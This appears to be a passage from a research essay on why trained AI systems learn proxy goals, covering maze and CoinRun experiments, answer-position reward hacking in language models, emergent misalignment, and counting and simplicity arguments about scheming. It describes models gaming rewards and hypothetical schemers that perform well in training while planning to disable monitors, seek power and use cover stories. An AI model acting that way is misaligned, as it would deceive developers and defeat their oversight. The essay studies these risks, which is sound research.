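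*Critical diversity* is the essay's term for the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. In its simulations, which used up to 10,000 environments, this number rose as the starting probability of reward-seeking fell. The relationship was roughly linear on log-log axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplied the required number by about the same factor. The pattern held when the environments differed in their starting points and learnabilities. Training on enough different environments might therefore overcome a strong initial bias against reward-seeking that would have survived longer training on one task.

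The author warns against taking the model's details seriously. The model sorts every attempt into reward-seeking or not, adds up transfer between environments linearly, and assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help an AI that does think about it. The last assumption is probably wrong, because a reward-seeking coder still has to know how to code. The author says that without this assumption, reward-seeking would be easier to reach.

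Other changes would have the opposite effect. One commenter on the essay argued that the model should include a penalty for reasoning about reward. If that reasoning mostly relies on local skill, training might develop the local skill and drop the extra step. The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The prediction about diversity therefore covers any habit that transfers well, and it applies to reward-seeking only if reward-seeking transfers better than the competing honest skills.

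Nobody has measured that, and the author doubts that existing training runs could settle it. The essay proposes that researchers start with small language models, create a skill gap in them, and make reward-seeking common enough to study. They could then train on one environment, check whether reward-seeking takes over faster when the gap is larger, and measure transfer to environments left out of training. Training on several environments at once would test the main prediction, that greater variety lets reward-seeking win even when it starts out rarer.

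## Experiments that move from an exact tie to a small gap

The calculations so far used a loss gap chosen in advance. Experimenters can also choose the gap, by training a system on tasks where two goals always agree and mixing in a known share of tasks where the goals disagree. They then test which goal the system pursues. When the share is zero, the goals are tied, and any larger share creates a gap.

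### A coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents on CoinRun levels, varying how often the coin lay at a random spot instead of at the far right end. Agents trained only with the coin at the end usually ran past it when it was moved. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed it far less often, and larger shares reduced the failures further.

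A player can also pick up a coin by running into it by chance, so the researchers worked out how often a player that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the players trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin still had some influence on them.

The tied levels also produced two different proxies inside one system. The training method uses a policy, which picks the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The policy learned to move right, and the critic learned to value the wall at the end of the level. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. When Langosco and colleagues let the player pass through the end wall, the player kept running right in all 114 trials, although the critic's estimate was highest just before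 the wall.

In their maze, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Mice trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the mice kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

One possible explanation is that a larger region breaks one tie and leaves another. If the region is five cells wide, a mouse that always runs to the exact corner will often miss the cheese and lose reward. But a mouse that goes to the cheese when the cheese is in the region, and otherwise runs to the corner, loses nothing, because training never puts the cheese anywhere else. The network that Mini and colleagues examined was trained with a five-by-five region and behaved much like this second mouse.

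### Tolerating rare mistakes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned these examples into a theory by classifying single mazes, which they call *levels*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal earns a return on the intended goal more than *C* below the best possible. Being non-distinguishing is a weaker condition than an exact tie. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns zero on the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing no matter how differently two mice behave.

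Suppose a share α of training levels is *C*-distinguishing, and that share rises to β in deployment. Let ε be the shortfall from the best return that training tolerates. The paper's first theorem shows that if α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the best training return is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than β*C* short of the best return for the intended goal. With β = 0.9 and *C* = 0.5, for example, a policy that looked nearly perfect in training would fall more than 0.45 short in deployment.

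A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can meet these conditions, but the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce it. A policy that always goes to the cheese is also within ε of the best.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee safety when α is larger than ε. If α is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, a mouse that ignores the cheese in half of the distinguishing levels still falls at most 0.05 short. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found partial failures of this kind when they kept the walls and starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Some mice collected it in most positions but not in others.

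### From one maze in 100,000 to one in ten

The experiments tested the theory in three simulated environments on small grids. The first was the maze with cheese in the corner. In the second, the maze also contained a dish, which usually shared a cell with the cheese, so "go to the dish" was the proxy goal. In the third, the mouse earned reward for opening chests and used up a key on each one. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so gathering keys early was a good strategy. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that kept gathering keys wasted time.

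Standard training sampled levels from a fixed mixture (*domain randomization*). Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1 and tested the mice on distinguishing levels only. Mice misgeneralized until the share reached about 10% in the tasks with cheese in the corner and with keys and chests, but about 1% was enough to prevent this in the task with cheese on a dish. Incompetence doesn't explain the failures, because the mice that failed did well on ordinary levels and scored highly when the researchers gave them points for the proxy goal.

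A shortage of data can't explain thresholds this high. In the corner environment, training lasted 200 million steps, and in each cycle 256 copies of the mouse took 128 steps each. If each copy got a new maze every cycle, training included about 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 1%, about 16,000 of them had displaced cheese, yet the mice still ran to the corner. By the earlier formula, an observer pooling all the data would need only about 2,500 mazes to detect a gap of 0.01. A preference for the corner, too little practice at reaching displaced cheese, or both must have outweighed a gap that was easy to detect in the data.

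Longer training helped a little. In the dish environment, mice trained with a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. Longer training helped less at smaller shares, and even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did worse than 200 million steps of most of the alternative methods described below.

That result leaves open whether longer training would work. At a share of 0.01%, 1.5 billion steps would include about 1,200 distinguishing mazes. The run with a share of 0.1% had included about 1,600 by step 200 million, when its mice were still failing.

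The researchers also used the dish environment to test inductive bias directly. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the walls, another the mouse and another the cheese. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish. The extra copies add no information or reward, so they don't change the loss gap. With only one dish grid, standard training was fairly robust even at small shares, and adding copies made it much more likely to produce dish-seekers.

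### Reliable cues and easy cues

Image classifiers had already shown a similar effect. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated a cue's *predictivity*, or how reliably it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. Each of their artificial examples combined a core cue, which alone gave the right label 90% of the time, with a shortcut cue. The shortcut was less predictive in most tests, but they made it more available by scaling it up in the input.

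Because both cues carried some information, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut a little. The experiments therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than an ideal classifier would. When the two cues were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and was 64 times the size of the core cue, networks still relied on it more than an ideal classifier would.

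Using only the shortcut would produce 15 errors in 100 examples instead of 10. Over the 3,200 training examples, that difference is about eight standard errors, so noise is again a poor explanation. Architecture mattered much more. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the shortcut, while linear networks, whose outputs are just weighted sums of their inputs, had little. A standard image network that had to classify pictures by the colours of a circle and a square showed the same preference. It relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable cue.

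Hermann and colleagues could set predictivity and availability separately because they built the data. In natural data, the two may rise and fall together. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation to the true label. If the same holds for goals, each extra distinguishing case could weaken a proxy in two ways, by lowering its reward and by making it harder to learn. The earlier calculations, which assume a fixed bias, would then overstate how long a proxy can persist.

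### Searching for the mazes where the mouse fails

When cases that distinguish the goals exist but are rare, training can use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary pick the levels where the current policy has the highest regret, which is its shortfall from the best attainable return. The policy then trains on those levels to minimize its worst-case regret, an objective called *minimax expected regret*.

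The adversary would choose only mazes with displaced cheese if the mouse runs to the corner. In the formula *D* = *q* × *c*, this raises *q* from one in ten thousand to 1, so a gap of 0.0001 becomes about 1. The adversary doesn't need to know that the corner is the proxy goal, only that the mouse does badly in those mazes.

Their second theorem is that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret falls at most ε short of the best return under any mixture of the available levels. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy could take the best route in every maze, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret over any mixture of levels is also at most ε. This bound doesn't depend on α, the share of distinguishing levels in ordinary training.

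This guarantee weakens if the mouse can't see the whole maze, because some regret may then be unavoidable. It also requires that developers can train on levels that distinguish the goals, and that the reward is correct on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases, and an adversary would then concentrate training on the mistakes.

Practical methods only approximate the adversary. The simpler of the two tested keeps a collection of 4,096 levels, samples new ones from the ordinary mixture and retains those with the highest estimated regret. The other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the levels it has kept, such as adding a wall. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, every version tested worked at a share of 1%, where standard training failed. When ACCEL had the exact regret of each level, it worked in all three environments at every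 share above zero, down to one in 100,000.

When the share is zero, these methods have no distinguishing levels to find. ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralization if its edits were allowed to move the cheese, but then the edits create distinguishing levels, so the goals are no longer tied.

Estimating regret is harder when nobody can calculate the best possible return. One practical estimate is the highest return the mouse has ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there. If the mouse has never reached the displaced cheese in some maze, its highest and average returns there are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret may be close to 1. In the environment with chests, high returns were especially hard to achieve by luck in the distinguishing levels with few chests, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training.

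Choosing the levels with the lowest return doesn't require estimating the best possible return, but it failed badly. The adversary mostly picked mazes where walls cut off the cheese. Such mazes made up around 80% of its collection for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the ordinary corner mazes. The mice learned to do little in any maze.

### When the answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into 1,266 four-option training questions. One version of the questions always had the correct answer at A, and the other had the options shuffled. They used reinforcement learning to train ten models from three families on each version, then tested them on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

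Many of the models trained with the answer at A kept choosing A. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose it 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about the same as guessing. After training on shuffled options, the same model had chosen A 33% of the time and scored 67%. Larger models in the same family mostly didn't do this, but size alone didn't prevent it. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

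The models had often kept their mathematical ability. In one case, a model correctly worked out that two drinks differed in price by $2, which was option D, and then answered A. To measure how often this happened, Mishra and colleagues had another language model judge the written reasoning. By this measure, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option on about 66% of the questions, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. A stricter check, which only compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, gave 19% and 0%.

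When the answer is always at A, solving the problem and choosing A are tied only for a model that solves every problem. A model that can solve only 67% of the problems earns an average of 0.67 by solving and 1 by choosing A, a gap of 0.33 in favour of the shortcut. This may partly explain why larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut, since a better solver has less to gain from it. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B was a good solver too.

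The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A an average of 77% of the time, compared with 27% after shuffled training. On a single question about choosing a career, it picked earning money by killing people in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B, so it had evidently learned to prefer the position rather than killing.

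Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps on shuffled mathematics questions, which turned the tie into a large gap in favour of solving. Some models recovered, but others kept choosing A too often, even in mathematics. Limited practice with other answers may have slowed the recovery, because the training method compares several answers to the same question. If all of them are A, they earn the same reward and none becomes more likely.

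After the extra training, two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. A tie can explain this even if the models learned what they were trained on. The extra training contained only mathematics, so a model that solves mathematics problems and chooses A everywhere else would incur no extra loss.

The study compared only two conditions, the answer always at A and fully shuffled, so it doesn't locate a threshold. Finding one would require training models with the answer at A in, say, 90%, 99% and 99.9% of questions.

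### Harmful advice in one field or in all

A tie of this kind can involve much more than the position of an answer. In *emergent misalignment*, a language model trained further on harmful material in one narrow field begins to behave badly in many others. Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the first results came out did not expect this effect.

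Suppose developers train a model on risky financial advice. A narrow solution gives bad advice about money and behaves well otherwise, while a broad solution is harmful in general. If both give the same financial answers with the same probabilities, they are exactly tied on the training data. The narrow solution changes less of what the model does, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the broad one much easier to reach. Soligo and colleagues compared the two using measures of efficiency and stability, which resemble the advantages of small weights and broad basins described earlier.

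A tie can become a gap in practice if one solution is more efficient than the other. If the narrow solution needs larger weight changes to fit the examples equally well, a short training run may reach a low loss with the broad solution first. The best broad and narrow solutions could still have equal loss, but the run would never get close enough to the narrow one for the tie to affect what the model learns.

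Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, to see whether any run avoided the broad solution. They looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved clearly better elsewhere, which would have suggested a narrower solution, and found none. The largest difference of this kind was small and shrank as they collected more test answers, as sampling error would. In most of their experiments, a lower loss on the harmful advice went with more misbehaviour in general.

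This evidence is weaker than a direct comparison of the two solutions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that are all misaligned. They varied the schedule but not the data, so the data favored the narrow solution no more than before.

The model's earlier training also mattered. Its internal activity on a test question before the harmful training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how badly it answered afterwards. Some of the damage may have had little to do with harmful intent, since training on the most popular answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum also caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the least popular ones.

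How far the misbehaviour spreads also depends on the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) trained a model on artificial tasks in five domains and then taught it bad responses in one of them. The bad behaviour spread further for tasks the model had originally learned well. This pattern comes from only six tasks, but it suggests that results from one narrow dataset may not carry over to another.

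Adding well-behaved answers to the training creates distinguishing cases. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of these answers appeared to erase the misalignment almost at once, but this result depended largely on the lengths of the responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could again push models into and out of misalignment repeatedly. As with the mice and the colour grids, a cue that nobody had listed among the candidates affected the outcome.

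### Thresholds outside the maze

The reinforcement-learning experiments that varied the share of distinguishing cases do not agree on a single threshold.

| Environment and training | Share of distinguishing cases at which misgeneralization largely stopped |
|---|---|
| CoinRun | 2% or less (the smallest non-zero share tested) |
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% |
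| Cheese on a dish, six grids for the dish | About 1% |
| The same, with longer training | About 0.1% |
| Cheese in the corner, with a search for high regret | 1% or less |

The share therefore depends on the environment, the length of training, how the agent sees the proxy and how levels are chosen. In the dish environment alone, longer training lowered the share about tenfold. A gap of 0.01 can be large enough in one setting and too small in another, so neither 1% nor 10% is a safe figure for a different system.

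Developers of a frontier language model would struggle even to calculate the share of training tasks that separate the intended goal from a proxy. In a maze, they know both goals and can check whether the cheese is in the corner. They can't do the same for millions of training tasks when they haven't thought of the proxy. They also can't find the best answer to an open-ended request by searching a graph, so the version of regret training that worked best in the mazes has no obvious equivalent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable systems will also make better adversaries. That would help to find rare failures, but the adversary would still need a good estimate of what a better policy could have achieved.

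A language model also has a different starting point from the mice, which began with random weights and had to find the cheese by chance before they could learn to seek it. The language model begins with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining and may already act on the intended goal much of the time. That could lower the threshold, since the model would be rewarded for the right behaviour from the beginning. But pretraining may also have left a strong tendency towards some other goal, which could raise the threshold.

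Narrow fine-tuning is also a limited stand-in for frontier training because it covers so few fields. A model trained only on financial advice loses no reward by becoming harmful in medicine or law. If the same run also rewarded good answers about medicine and law, a generally harmful model would lose reward on a large share of the tasks, and the tie would become a wide gap in reward. A model that was harmful only in a field the training left out would still lose no reward.

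## Arguments about scheming and misgeneralization that assume a tie

Several well-known arguments about scheming rest on the premise that a schemer and a model with the intended goal would do equally well in training. If so, reward doesn't determine which one training produces, and each argument depends on a second, usually weaker premise about what does.

Carlsmith calls this way of arguing the *extra criteria* frame, in which training selects for high reward and also, independently, for other properties such as simplicity. In his other frame, simplicity matters only if it helps a model earn more reward, which would create a loss gap. As possible evidence of extra criteria, he mentions networks that keep improving on new data after they stop making errors on their training data, much as in grokking. But zero errors doesn't imply an exact tie, because cross-entropy loss can still fall.

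Carlsmith compares training to a person who tries very hard to buy the cheapest house but also has other, poorly understood preferences. To predict which house this person buys, Carlsmith would look mainly at price. In an exact tie, all the houses cost the same, so only the other preferences could help predict the choice.

### Counting the goals that lead to scheming

The *counting argument* for expecting schemers, as Carlsmith presents it, has four steps:

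1. Models that aren't schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward. If the reward is for gold coins, they must want gold coins, the reward itself, or something that goes very closely with getting coins.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Wanting paperclips, staples or happiness could each give it a reason to do well in training and gain power later.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that earn high reward than possible non-schemers that do.
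4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Steps 1 and 2 assume the tie, because they treat all these models as earning high reward. They also assume that scheming works. Most long-term goals would give a model no reason to scheme if training would change its goals no matter how well it performed, or if it had little chance of gaining power. The bias enters at step 4, with the words "other things being equal".

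The strict version of the argument goes directly from the third step to the fourth. On the most natural reading, it assumes that every model earns the same reward and fits the inductive bias equally well, so training is equally likely to produce any of them. Carlsmith doubts that training is so indifferent, just as Bob may still eat Mexican food in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one because he likes it better.

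Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the *hazy* counting argument. On this argument, there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training avoids them all. This version still assumes a tie, but it treats training's bias among the goals as unknown instead of assuming that each goal is equally likely. The number of goals still matters. A model could also perform well because it wants its developers to get a raise, but Carlsmith would not take that possibility as seriously, since so few goals lead to it. He calls the argument unprincipled but says it still moves him.

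He also warns against giving large counts too much weight. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of remaining goals, 100 steps could cancel that advantage, and a large training run has far more steps than that.

This response doesn't work in an exact tie, because the schemer earns as much reward as the alternatives, so no update can weaken it for earning less. The response requires either a loss gap or a bias against schemers.

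### Networks that could have memorized

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, applies the same reasoning to a question with a known answer: whether trained networks work on new data. A network that learns a general rule must compute something fairly specific, while one that memorizes its training data can do anything on new data. By this reasoning, there are more ways to memorize, so training should produce networks that fail on new data.

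Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. The training data put no constraint on the answers to the rest of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits the 992 answers gets almost all the others wrong, yet the trained network did well on new problems. Bad solutions are also not hard to find. In another experiment they describe, researchers deliberately produced classifiers that fitted the training data almost perfectly but were right less than 53% of the time on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training of the same network reached 98.5%, although some of the bad solutions were close by.

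Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, not on any fact about training. Equal weight on each goal makes a schemer almost certain. Equal weight on each of four kinds of model (those with the intended goal, those with a proxy goal, reward-seekers and schemers) gives a 25% chance of a schemer, and equal weight on "schemer" and "not a schemer" gives 50%.

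The objection succeeds against the strict argument. Counting needs a *measure*, a rule for how much weight to give each possibility, and the relevant measure is the probability that actual training would produce that possibility. Carlsmith accepts that the space of goals needs a measure and uses "count" only loosely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also appeals to the large number of possible schemers, and one commenter on it likewise objected that such counts are invalid without a discussion of which networks training tends to produce.

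One could try to supply the measure by counting weight settings instead of goals or functions. Many settings can compute the same function, so a rule that is rare among functions may be common among settings. Counting settings is closer to what training works with, but nobody has measured what share of them would produce schemers.

In a comment on the essay, Carlsmith replied that the success of neural networks on new data may be weak evidence about schemers. If Bob played golf in a city with many more cinemas than golf courses, that shows he likes golf. But someone who knows nothing about his taste in food should still consider the large number of Chinese restaurants when guessing where he eats. Success on new data would count against scheming only if it revealed a bias toward some property that schemers lack, and Carlsmith couldn't identify one. "Behaves similarly on new data" doesn't obviously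 work, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Simplicity is another candidate, but it might favour schemers.

Another reply is that tied goals, by definition, also agree on the tests researchers usually run, which use new examples of the same kind as the training data. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner passes every test in which the cheese is in the corner. Good results on such tests are evidence that training favors rules over memorization, but not that it favors one tied rule over another. Belrose and Pope also cite findings that training performance predicts performance on test data that look fairly different. Those findings are more relevant, though the mouse and the CoinRun player show that such generalization can fail.

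### What a frog snaps at

Belrose and Pope also question whether tied goals are a real problem. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at black dots eats as well as one that aims at flies, so natural selection can't favour either aim. Fodor took this as a difficulty for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise inner aim for selection to get right, and that evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

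That may be right about frogs, and it fits the behavioural reading of "goal" used for the mouse. But it doesn't remove the tie. If someone flicks a black pellet past the frog, the two descriptions predict different behaviour, and one of them will be wrong. A schemer and a model with the intended goal would also behave differently once the schemer could safely act, and developers care about that situation even if training never includes it.

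### Simpler goals and simpler networks

The simplicity argument starts from the same tie, in which schemers and other models earn equally high reward, but replaces the count with the premise that training favours simpler models. Its other premise is that schemers can have simpler goals, because so many different goals could lead a model to scheme.

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". It could refer to the length of a computer program that does what the network does, but that length depends on the programming language. He prefers to ask how many weights the network needs for the job. In a third sense, a model is simpler if it was more probable to begin with. Training then favours simple models by definition, so the argument gives no independent reason to expect a schemer. He cites experiments in which networks with randomly chosen weights tended to compute simpler functions,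 which is some evidence for a real bias toward simplicity, but those experiments concerned functions with yes-or-no inputs, not goals.

The saving from a simpler goal may also be tiny. A schemer has to understand honesty, helpfulness and reward to do well in training, so it still needs the weights that represent those concepts. A simpler goal can save weights only in whatever turns a concept into a goal, which Carlsmith pictures as a pointer to an entry in a database. If a model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 weights compared with a model whose goal has an average label, which is one part in twenty billion of a network with a trillion weights.

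Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why simplicity matters. If it matters because spare weights can be used to earn more reward, a saving of 50 bits is negligible. But if training chose among equally rewarded models with a probability that halved for every extra bit, a rule familiar from formal theories of simplicity, the same saving would multiply a model's odds by 2^50, or about a million billion. That rule would also penalize any extra machinery a schemer needed for deciding when to defect, and 51 bits of machinery would outweigh the saving. We don't know whether gradient descent follows anything like this rule, so the argument can yield almost any odds.

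Carlsmith also notes that if training selects very strongly for simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" happens to be the simplest long-term goal, then training on gold coins should produce a hydrogen-maximizer. He is sceptical of this odd prediction. Concepts that matter in training may be easier to turn into goals, but this would help the intended goal and reward-seeking as well as schemer goals.

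Belrose and Pope think the known biases make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. This is better than a counting argument because it relies on a bias that researchers can measure, but it is still indirect. The experiment with year labels shows that networks can respond sharply to a subtle cue, although the researchers had scripted this behaviour.

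Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an earlier source of these arguments, was more cautious than some later versions. Hubinger says that researchers do not understand these biases well, so he estimates the likelihood of deception separately under two accounts of them.

### Motives learned from human text

A different bias breaks the same tie in favour of ordinary motives. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from what a language model learns in pretraining. To predict what a person or fictional character will say next, the network needs some model of that character's beliefs and aims, which they call a *persona*. Later training pushes the network towards responses that a helpful, knowledgeable and ethical person might give. The network could fit this training by adapting a persona it already has or by developing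 a new kind of agent from scratch.

They argue that deep learning is likely to reuse what already exists, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals. If this bias premise holds, the number of goals that could lead to scheming matters much less than which characters the network can already portray. For example, "maximize staples" is a possible goal, but few characters in human writing have it.

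Some of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment. Training a model to write insecure code can make it harmful in unrelated conversations, but training it on the same code does not have this effect if the prompts ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who writes insecure code unasked is probably malicious or careless, while someone who writes it on request is following instructions. They also cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI systems behaving well or badly to the pretraining text. More descriptions of good behaviour led to a better-behaved assistant after later training, and more descriptions of bad behaviour led to a worse one. This study supports the argument more directly because the researchers changed the bias and saw the outcome change.

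None of this shows that pretraining favours honesty. Human writing includes ambitious, resentful and deceitful characters, and many fictional AIs that turn on their makers. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished phrase about keeping its secret goal hidden, the model gave "making paperclips" as the goal. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that later training encouraged this. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and the model apparently drew on those stories. A bias towards familiar characters could therefore produce a schemer, if that is the character the training best evokes.

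It is also unclear how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains. Marks and colleagues consider the view that the network is a neutral simulator and only the persona has aims, and also the view that the network has alien aims of its own and plays the persona to serve them. They are unsure where the truth lies. Networks trained from scratch on board games show that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without any persona, so much more reinforcement learning might weaken the influence of pretraining. Marks and colleagues saw no sign of this during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they base this on impression rather than measurement.

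### Different motives, identical behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines both parts of these arguments, the selection of rewarded behaviour and the prior tendencies that make some motives more likely than others. If selection were perfect and exactly one way of behaving did best, every surviving motive would produce that behaviour.

At least three kinds of model could then look identical in training. Reward-seekers and schemers would both do whatever earned the most reward. The third kind has several narrower proxies, such as making tests pass and pleasing the user, that training has tuned until they always lead to the best-rewarded action. All three would exploit a faulty test, so catching a model exploiting one doesn't reveal which kind it is.

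Their later behaviour could differ greatly. A capable reward-seeker might find new ways to interfere with whatever scores it, and a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it. The bundle of proxies is less likely to carry out a competent plan unlike anything in training, because its parts were tuned only for situations that came up there.

The claim of identical behaviour depends on a task having a single best way to behave, and many tasks don't have one. For example, two different programs can pass every test, and a schemer might choose the one that is harder to inspect while a reward-seeker picks either. The two models would then earn equal reward without being exactly tied, and developers could separate them by also scoring how easy the code is to read. The counting and simplicity arguments require only equal reward. This makes their first premise easier to satisfy, but it also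 gives developers more ways to make it false.

### Which goals are plausibly tied

The next table gives a rough judgement of how close some pairs of goals would come to an exact tie.

| Pair | What would separate them in training | How close to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Two schemers with different long-term goals | Very little, if both perform well to gain power later | Probably very close |
| A reward-seeker and a schemer | A chance to give up reward for power, or a cost to the schemer's extra reasoning | Possibly close |
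| A reward-seeker and a bundle of proxies | Any task where the proxies miss some available reward | Close only if the bundle is very well tuned |
| The intended goal and reward-seeking | Any task where the grader rewards a wrong answer | Close only if grading is nearly perfect |
| Gold coins and gold things in general | A gold cupcake | Exact until one appears |

The best candidates for a tie are two schemers with different goals. A schemer that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would both conclude that they should do well in training for now, and could then reason in the same way about every task. But the counting argument gets its large number mostly by counting schemers that tie with each other. The argument works only if they also tie with models that aren't schemers, which is much less certain. If scheming lowers reward even slightly, it does so for every schemer in the count.

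Carlsmith states the condition explicitly in his summary, where he asks why anyone would assume that training had avoided schemers *if* many goals lead to scheming and schemers perform close to optimally. "Close to optimally" allows a small gap, so his question also covers some cases that are not ties.

### When "the proxy is simpler" is an explanation

Arguments about goal misgeneralization often take this form: the cheese and the corner fit the mouse's training equally well, the corner is simpler, so the mouse learns to go to the corner. Researchers can check the first claim by looking at where the cheese was in the training mazes. The second claim is about inductive bias, and it needs evidence other than the mouse's choice. Calling the corner simpler because the mouse learned it uses "simple" in Carlsmith's third sense, in which it only means "probable".

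Scimeca and colleagues collected evidence of this kind when they measured how hard each visual cue was to learn, but few studies of goals have done anything similar. A verbal description is a poor guide to how easily a goal is learned. The goal "go to the dish" is no simpler when six grids mark the dish than when one does, but mice were much more likely to learn it with six.

The proxy also isn't necessarily the simpler goal. A language model may already have a good representation of "do what the user asked" from pretraining, while a proxy that matches it on every training task could be complicated. In the gold example, "gold things" is a shorter description than "gold coins", but a model that has seen only coins might find coins easier to pick out. Predicting which goal a model will learn in a tie therefore requires evidence about bias, whether the prediction favors the intended goal or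 the proxy.

### From a tie to a probability

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that is coherently goal-directed, knows it is in training, and has learned diverse long tasks by standard methods. He says this is a gut estimate. Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1% or less for scheming that emerges spontaneously in future AI systems. The estimates are for slightly different things, since only Carlsmith's assumes that the model is goal-directed and knows it is in training.

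Even so, going from 25% to 0.1% means cutting the odds by a factor of about 330. If schemers and other models are exactly tied, good behaviour in training can't justify any part of that change, nor can it justify a move towards certainty that the model is a schemer. A tie is a reason to be uncertain and to study the inductive bias, for example by varying the pretraining text as Tice and colleagues did, but it is not a reason to treat the tied goals as equally likely.

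## Arguments about scheming and misgeneralization that rest on a reward difference

Other arguments about scheming rest on the premise that one candidate goal earns more reward than another, so training favours it. Anyone making such an argument has to show which goal earns more, and that the difference is too large for noise, early stopping or inductive bias to cancel.

Carlsmith calls the general approach the *contributors to reward* frame. In this frame, training selects only for high reward, and a property such as simplicity matters only if it helps a model earn more. The simplicity argument for schemers must then also claim that a schemer's simpler goal takes up fewer weights, and that the network uses the spare weights to do its task better and so earns more reward. Under the extra-criteria frame, training could favor the schemer for its simplicity even if it earned no more reward.

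The frame expresses every consideration in terms of reward, but someone then has to estimate the amounts, such as how much reward a spare weight is worth. Carlsmith adds that training selects the highest-reward model only if noise and slack don't interfere. When two goals earn exactly the same reward, the frame can't be used to predict which one the model will learn.

### What scheming costs

The main argument of this kind against schemers is that scheming takes extra thought. A schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. It has to keep checking whether it can escape or take over, and its developers may fake such opportunities to catch it. If it sabotages their work in the meantime, it also needs cover stories. The resulting disadvantage is called the *speed cost* of scheming.

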